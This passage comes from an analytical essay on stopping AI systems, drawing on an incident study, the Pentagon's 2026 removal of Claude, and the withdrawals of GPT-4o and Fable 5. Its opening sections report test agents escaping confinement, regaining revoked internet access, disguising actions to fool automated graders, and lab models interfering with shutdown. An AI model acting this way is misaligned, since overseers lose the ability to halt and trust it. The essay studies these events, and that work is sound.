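The incident therefore counts against the organizational thesis. It does not fit neatly under any of the three conditions for a stop, though, because the people at OpenAI who could have ended the test did not understand the problem until the damage was done.

### Resistance to shutdown

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems outside the laboratory, too, now work against the controls meant to hold or halt them. The incident is strong evidence that they work against being held. The agents broke out of their confinement, and on July 8, a day after testing resumed, they regained the internet access and the message channel that OpenAI had just taken away. The evidence on halting is weaker, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and getting around a restriction for that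 purpose is different from refusing an order to stop.

Some agents also disguised what they were doing, which could mislead anyone deciding whether to stop them. METR found small-scale disguises in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reported that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors see. It also reported that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, with little sign that they were trying to fool people.

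In laboratory experiments that Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published in 2025, some leading models of the time interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. How often they did so varied with the wording, including how clear and emphatic that instruction was.

The results of such tests also depend on what the researchers count as resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) scores pleading or arguing against a shutdown as strong resistance, but offering to finish tasks or export data first as no resistance. A model that argues and then stops would fail this test, but it would meet the narrower requirement of model shutdownability if it did not manipulate anyone.

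### Perez's study of AI incidents

Perez, a law professor, studied the AI Incident Database to find out what happens outside the laboratory. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains this public catalog, which collects reports of alleged harms and near harms that would not have occurred without an AI system. The May 2026 version, which predates the Hugging Face attack, contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003.

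Perez used 80 of these to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they coded whether the AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm. The study excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

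In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies or other private institutions halted their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff built into the system, which is what most people imagine a "kill switch" to be, stopped it in only 32.

The 80% figure is a poor measure of how often people fail when they try to stop an AI. The database lists things that went wrong, and in many of these incidents nobody may have tried to stop the AI. If a company quietly switches off a suspect system before it hurts anyone, the database probably won't include it. The database also overrepresents recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes, and half of its incidents date from 2024 or later.

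The figure also depends on what Perez counts as a stop. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count, so Perez coded "no stop" for a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

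Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist an attempt to stop it. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first corrections. Neither is a clear case of an AI trying to stay on. The taxi may have misread the situation, and a fault can persist after a first repair without the system resisting. The low count is also weak evidence about more capable agents, since most of the systems had little autonomy.

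### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have used an available one. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a technically available stop in 506 of these, and the technology did not exist yet in the remaining 126. Perez coded no incident as one in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

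Authority was the missing element in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, but only 20% of physical harm. Perez's example of missing technology is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's driver-assistance system did not distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. At the time, no real-time mechanism existed that could have detected the hazard and stopped the car.

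Much of the legal share comes from one coding rule. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. According to the coding rules, platforms also cannot reliably screen such content in advance, and Perez acknowledges that a reader who gives this more weight would classify many of these cases as technical.

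Autonomy matters as well. The study calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over multiple steps and acts on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars. An assistive system supports a human decision. Perez gives the rate of stops at each level of autonomy and the number of cases in which authority or technology was missing. Subtraction yields the number of available stops that nobody used:

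| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Among agentic systems, the technology to stop the system was missing six times as often as the authority to do so. This is the study's best evidence that a lack of technical means is the main obstacle, and it concerns the kind of system that companies are now adopting fastest. But the numbers are small, and 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots, while only six involved software agents like OpenAI's. It was also more common for a way to stop the system to exist but go unused (47 cases) than for the technology to be missing (30 cases).

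The counts make all these classifications look more certain than they are. The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but because "no stop" was so common, they would have matched in about 63% by chance. On feasibility they matched in 60%, against about 41% by chance. Both chance figures follow from the agreement statistics that Perez reports. There is no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology, and Perez describes the coding of autonomy as the least reliable.

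The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing harder ones, and changed the answers in five. The main results hold when Perez counts only the incidents on which both models agreed from the start, so random disagreement probably does not explain them. That check would not catch mistakes that both models tend to make.

### Unwillingness to bear the cost

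The feasibility scale's most important limitation for the organizational thesis is that it doesn't record what an operator would lose by stopping the system. It has separate codes for stops that were used, available but unused, absent, and impossible. An available but unused stop gets the same code whether the operator failed to notice the harm, thought it minor, or decided that the work could not go on without the system.

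The 506 cases of missing authority are ambiguous too. A legal power to compel a stop matters mainly when whoever runs the system won't stop it voluntarily. People who use AI for fraud or malicious deepfakes won't stop because they intend the harm, not because they depend on the system. The reason is less clear for COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used for years to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew. Perez codes this as a legal gap because no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing the tool. Yet a court can stop consulting a score on its own. Perez also writes that the tool had been "absorbed into the process", which could mean that the courts had come to depend on it, or only that they were used to it and trusted it.

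The study is therefore compatible with very different views of how much dependence matters. If cost explained all 340 unused stops, it would have prevented a stop nearly three times as often as missing technology did, even excluding the legal cases. If cost explained none of the unused stops or legal cases, dependence would have played no part in the 972 incidents that nobody stopped.

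## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows in more detail than Perez's data what an organization loses by stopping an AI, because the order was public and officials and contractors described the expected losses to reporters. Although the order came from the President and the model did not resist, the Pentagon needed more than seven months to carry it out.

### The only model on classified networks

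American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that it was still the only one deployed there in March 2026. Its main task was to sift and summarize large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

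In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked the model to do.

In January 2026, after the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the Pentagon's leaders seem to have discovered how much they relied on Claude. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, took it as a threat to the military's access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael's account of warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the software might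 go down or refuse a request in the next operation. Michael said it was a "whoa moment" to learn that the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude therefore helped start the dispute and later slowed the removal. Michael feared that somebody else would stop Claude in the middle of a fight. That fear was misplaced, at least for models already in use, which only the Pentagon and its contractors could turn off. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

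### The order of February 27

On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the military had to get rid of Claude and the second that it could not do without it.

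The order that followed had the same tension, because it dismissed Anthropic while requiring it to stay for the transition. On February 27 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the same post he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he signed on March 3, and said that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months to allow "a seamless transition". Anthropic did not want to obstruct the removal, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

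In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. According to CBS News, these included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Davies could grant exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists". Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that these exemptions could extend past the deadline. The rule was reasonable, but it let the units that depended most on Claude keep it longest.

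Civilian agencies got no such grace period, and many of them acted at once. That same day, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on March 3, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, but it evidently did not yet know what it would lose, since on March 2 it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

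These agencies show how quickly an organization can cut off a model when it has to. They also had less to lose than the military, which would explain why they moved faster, as the organizational thesis predicts. But the comparison is limited because the President gave the military more time from the start, so nobody knows how it would have handled an immediate order. The civilian agencies' experience was also short, because the California court suspended the orders on March 26 while it considered the case. Some agencies may have managed easily without Claude for four weeks but would have struggled to do so for a year.

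### What the removal would cost

The best evidence of what the Pentagon loses by switching Claude off comes from a March 2026 Reuters article, carried by Air Force Times. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of them anonymously. Their complaints mix several kinds of loss, which have different remedies.

Some of the loss was technical. Before a new model can run on a military or classified network, the system that uses it must be recertified. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor gave no estimate more specific than months. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers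 elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In the formula for switch-off cost, recertification lengthens T, the time until a replacement is running, while the rebuilding and the lost agents add to K, the one-off costs.

Staff could also do some of the work manually. One official said they were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some of the queries of large datasets that Claude had handled. This was slower, and the official called the whole shift wasteful, but the queries still got done. Wartime intelligence analysis was harder to do manually. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the order. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. He was describing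 AI in general, and it is unclear how much of this pace depended on Claude. Analysts could presumably have gone back to reading the reports themselves, but they could not have sustained a campaign at that speed.

There is less evidence on retraining. One contractor said that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". People who have learned to use one chatbot can apply some of that skill to the next, so retraining was probably a smaller problem than the technical ones. It could still matter where users had been hard to persuade, because a forced change might lead some of them to give up on AI altogether, which would reduce dependence unintentionally.

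Much of the resistance came from people who thought Claude was better. The same contractor called it "the best" and complained that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Such a preference is easy to mistake for dependence, but a unit that moves from an excellent tool to a good one may lose little output even if its members complain a great deal. If the replacement really is worse, however, there is a loss that continues after the switch, which the formula omits because it covers only the period before a replacement has taken over.

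By September Michael was reporting the opposite preference. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was a party to the dispute and had good reason to praise the replacements. But the models had also changed in six months, and a preference for one is unlikely to last long when the best model changes so often.

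### Waiting for a reversal

Some staff delayed because they expected the order not to last. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to move quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

Waiting was a sensible bet for anyone with a lot to rebuild. Suppose replacing a set of workflows costs $2 million and there is an even chance of a settlement first. A manager who waits saves $1 million on average, provided the unit can still meet the deadline if no settlement comes. The expected saving rises with the one-off replacement cost, so the most dependent units had the strongest reason to treat the order as provisional.

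They also had some grounds for thinking that it was. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement on the contract. As late as September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that did not entirely agree about Anthropic. Stop authority was at its strongest here, in the sense that nobody in the Pentagon outranked the people who gave the order, but the order's effect still depended on whether people believed it would stand.

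A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. The six-month phase-out was meant to give staff time to prepare for Claude's removal, but it also let them build more workflows that relied on Claude, increasing the dependence that made it hard to remove.

### Where seven months went

The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the changes through internal memos. Together with the court's order and the later statements by officials, they give this sequence:

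| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announced the phase-out | August 27 |
| Early March | Davies gave commanders 180 days | September 2 |
| March 26 | The California court suspended the orders but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers | |
| April 2 | Davies issued a second memo with a new 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issued its own order | |
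| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products by August 1 | September 1 for these contractors |
| September 10 | Michael said that about 90% had moved | |
| Early October | The Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products | |

Not all of this time went into replacing Claude. The April memo was almost identical to the March one, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It came a week after the California court's injunction, so the Pentagon most likely rewrote its order to comply and reset the deadline. If so, the litigation accounts for nearly four weeks of the delay. The Air Force then took seven weeks to issue an order of less than a page. Breaking Defense found no explanation for this. The Air Force may have been planning the work or reluctant to do it, but large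 organizations can also be this slow without any special reason.

Contractors also had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application calls an Anthropic model. Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complicated, before anyone tried to remove the code without disrupting operations that depended on it. Because people cannot turn off a model they haven't found, this obstacle belongs with the missing technical means of the earlier cases, and it would remain even if every contractor could manage without Claude.

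No judge ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude, though the lawsuits could affect how people expected the dispute to end. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but it described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". In a separate case about a designation under another law, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, reasoning that doing so would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The same court upheld the designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and in October a group of former officials asked it to reconsider (Vincent, *Former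 U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

### Two accounts of the end

Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on the BBC's, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was in several systems.

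The two accounts of Maven may be compatible. An organization can move its daily work to a new model and leave the old one connected, either as a backup or because some minor function still calls it. Michael may have meant that the work had moved, while the BBC's sources meant that the old model was still connected. One side may also have been wrong. Michael wanted to show that the transition was going well, and outsiders can't check what the anonymous sources saw. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in early June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, which fits a move during the summer better than one in the spring.

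The disagreement affects how much the case shows about heavy dependence, because Maven is the best-documented example of software built around Claude. If Maven had switched to another model by early summer, even a deeply embedded model took only a few months to replace, and the systems that took longer were less important. If Maven was still using Claude in late September, the system that relied on Claude most was among the last to stop using it.

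On either account the Pentagon moved faster than Saunders had predicted. It may have sped up certification, and it had a head start because by early March OpenAI had signed an agreement and xAI had been cleared for classified work. The estimate of 12 to 18 months may also have been too pessimistic. When somebody proposes a shutdown, the people asked how hard it would be to give up the tool are often those who want to keep it, so they may overrate their dependence on it, just as managers may overrate their fallback.

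The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also did not look complete at every stage. The California court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, apparently while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

### How much of the delay was dependence

On its face, the case meets the test for the organizational thesis. People with unquestioned power over the Pentagon's software ordered the Pentagon to stop using an AI, and the AI did nothing to prevent this, yet stopping took over seven months. But the original order allowed for nearly all of that time, and the Pentagon finished only about five weeks after the deadline.

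The Pentagon's dependence on Claude is the most plausible reason it allowed six months for the removal. Hegseth wanted a "seamless" transition, and the exemption for missions with no alternative confirms that the Pentagon expected gaps in service. However, the six months don't show how fast the military could have removed Claude, because nothing forced its leaders to hurry. The civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours, and no report suggests that the military couldn't have done the same and accepted slower analysis. The Pentagon was able to choose its own date, unlike customers whose supplier withdraws a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

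It also matters whether the Pentagon's leaders believed Claude was dangerous. In a memo of March 2, Michael called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat" and warned that the company might disable or alter the model during combat. The military then reportedly went on using Claude in a war. If Michael and Hegseth believed the memo, they kept using a system they thought could fail their troops in battle because they could not yet replace it, which would be a very strong case of dependence overriding safety.

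The California court concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, citing Michael's friendly email of March 4, the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and the lack of any evidence that Anthropic had tampered with its models. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. But that deference is not evidence that the danger was real, and the email is hard to reconcile with serious alarm. More likely, the Pentagon wanted to be rid of an awkward supplier and saw little risk in taking its time. If so, the seven months are good evidence that replacing an embedded model is slow and expensive, but weak evidence of what an organization would do if it were afraid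 of one.

### More models

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI. On August 31 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for AI tools, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The OpenAI product, which was for unclassified work, had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The switch may not have settled the original dispute. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI hastily added surveillance limits of the kind Anthropic had asked for, after criticism from its own staff and the public.

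Michael concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. He wanted several suppliers on the same terms, since the leading model might change every month. With several certified models on the classified networks, the Pentagon could drop any one of them much sooner than it dropped Claude. Having several models would help much less if a flaw affected all of them, or if commanders had reason to distrust AI analysis in general, because people would then have to do the analysis instead.

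Some of the officials Vincent interviewed in September were moving further from that alternative. One complained that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The difference was due more to the portal than to the loss of Claude, since GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Another had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly so that they would learn to use it. The Pentagon was becoming less dependent on any single supplier, but an office with such a rule is likely to find it harder to work without any AI.

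## Models withdrawn by their suppliers: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon set its own deadline, but customers can't do that when a supplier withdraws a model that runs on computers the supplier controls. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, and in June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model. Customers had no say in either decision and almost no warning. Yet paying users could use GPT-4o again within five days, and Fable 5 was available again within three weeks.

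### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original, as Wu calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o along with seven other models. OpenAI gave simplicity as its reason, and its *ChatGPT release notes* describe GPT-5 as a single system that combines the best of the earlier models and switches between them automatically. The notes put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million that September but give no figure for GPT-4o.

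Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) notes that ChatGPT accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. Developers kept GPT-4o through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model, so the withdrawal affected people who used it inside ChatGPT but not companies that had built products on it.

Many users protested online, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers had been canceling their subscriptions, so OpenAI was losing money as well as goodwill.

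Only some of the protesters wrote about their work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X from nine days in August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an attachment to it, often as a companion. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that they may not represent the many users who posted nothing.

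Users' attachment to a model, like the Pentagon staff's preference for Claude, is different from dependence, but it can also get a withdrawn model restored. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Such a model would become hard to turn off even if it disobeyed no one and had no goal of survival.

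OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for being dangerous, so bringing it back doesn't show that the company would restart a system it feared. But OpenAI did know the model had problems. In April 2025 it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, and shortly before launching GPT-5 it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users who were emotionally dependent on the model had an especially strong motive to demand its return.

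### Fable 5 goes off in an evening

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Two days later, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials first spent hours on the morning of June 12 trying, without success, to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The legal order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the log of a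 script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The calls began to fail at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

The directive required Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both versions for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The lack of technology, which prevented a stop in many of Perez's incidents, here made the stop much broader than the government had ordered.

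Anthropic's refusal that morning also shows how much stop authority can matter. The company could turn the model off but declined when officials asked, then did so within five hours of a legal order. It may have wanted to protect its revenue, but it also disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that the bypass was narrow, and that a standard this strict would halt nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness".

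### What customers fell back on

Anthropic left its other models running, and users who tried Fable 5 got an error message telling them to switch to one of these, Opus 4.8. Some software made the switch automatically. The software company Cosmic told its customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any agents it had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until somebody switched them back.

Other customers had more trouble. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers' automated work had frozen partway through tasks and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. It did not name these companies or say how much they lost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that even switching to Opus 4.8 might require a company to check its promises to customers, its rules on data and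 its validation procedures. The consulting firm Gartner advised pausing any work that could not tolerate lower quality. The advice was sensible, but it does not show that anyone suffered a serious loss.

Anthropic also shows little sign of lasting damage. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch kept its forecast of the company's annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, reasoning that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order did not affect. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But this warning describes possible risks and does not measure what the June suspension cost.

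The documented harm to customers therefore consists of interrupted tasks and hasty substitutions. Companies seldom publicize such losses, so the real harm may have been greater. Some of it would have been work that never started. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would otherwise have taken its engineers over two months. A company planning something similar for late June had to wait or use a weaker model.

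### Did it matter that Fable 5 was new?

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so they had built little on it. Most had been using older Claude models the week before, and those models could take over most of the work almost at once. This probably explains why the suspension did so little visible harm. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but this presumably counts everyone who had access, whether or not they had tried it.

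It is a poor explanation of why the suspension was so quick, as the comparison with GPT-4o shows:

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in public use | 451 days | 3 days |
| Who decided on the withdrawal | OpenAI | US government |
| Stated reason | A simpler product | National security |
| Main replacement | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Who could allow a return | OpenAI | US government |
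| Time until return | Up to 5 days, for paying users | 19 days |

OpenAI gave users no more warning than Anthropic did, even though OpenAI's users had relied on GPT-4o for over a year. Suppliers withdraw models quickly mainly because they can act without waiting for their customers to prepare. Customers bear most of the disruption, which affects the supplier only later, through complaints and cancellations. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself time because it had to carry out the removal and would also lose the service.

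Fable 5's newness and the availability of older models both limited the disruption, so their effects are also hard to separate. An order against every Claude model would have been a much harder test, because customers would have lost the models they had built their products on, along with the obvious replacement.

### The conditions for Fable's return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios reported the next day that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

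Nobody has published a formal list of conditions, but Anthropic did two things before the return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier, which government researchers tested, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around their safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. These promises concern future releases rather than the reported flaw, so the two sides were probably also settling a wider dispute about who controls the release of powerful models.

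The suspension may not have removed much danger. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, customers who followed the error message's advice switched to a model with the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government may have feared that the same bypass would allow something worse. Still, when people stop one AI by switching to another, they need to check whether the replacement has the same flaw.

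### Stopping and staying stopped

Both suppliers stopped their models easily. Keeping them off was a separate problem, because the cost of a stop grows every day. Take again a service worth $1 million a day. An organization whose fallback carries 95% of the work loses $50,000 a day without the AI, and one whose fallback carries 30% loses $700,000. Either can probably afford to switch the AI off for an evening while it investigates. After 19 days, the length of the Fable suspension, the first organization has lost $950,000 and the second $13.3 million. Dependence may therefore do little to prevent a stop but still cause it to end early.

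In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim proposes the term "reactivation resistance" for the ability to keep a system offline as institutional, social and psychological pressure to restart it builds. Kim distinguishes this from the ability to stop the system and argues that AI safety research has neglected it. Kim also thinks that regular use of an AI erodes this resistance. Kim followed 234 university students in Singapore over time and found that habitual use predicted growing attachment. This makes the idea plausible but does not show that attached people give in to pressure to restart a system.

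Kim's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which, Kim writes, the system changed providers and never fully stopped. When one AI is substituted for another, nobody has to resist restarting the old one. GPT-4o is a better example because OpenAI turned off a particular model and then, under pressure, turned it back on without changing it first.

An organization's ability to resist this pressure also depends on who controls the restart. OpenAI was losing subscribers and could restore GPT-4o whenever it liked. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back from the first evening but needed the government's consent to restore it. That requirement probably did more than the company's own resolve to keep the model off until the new classifier was ready. Perez found that none of forty legal and policy instruments on AI fully settles when a stopped system may resume, so the arrangement was improvised.

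Keeping a system off is valuable only while there is good reason to fear it. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, 19 days was too long, and a government better able to resist pressure would have prolonged a mistake. An organization needs to be able to wait for evidence and be willing to restart the system when the evidence is reassuring.

OpenAI did not reverse its second decision to retire GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. By then it had made its newer models warmer and given users more control over their tone. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure may understate how many people cared, because free users could not choose it. Business customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom versions of ChatGPT they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT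 models*. The protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

Even then, GPT-4o was not completely off. Developers could still reach a version of it through the API, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users building their own substitutes before the retirement. This did not matter much because the retirement was meant to simplify a product. If OpenAI had considered the model dangerous, it would have had to close the API too, and it could not have waited six months for most users to move on.

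## What happens to work when AI tools go down

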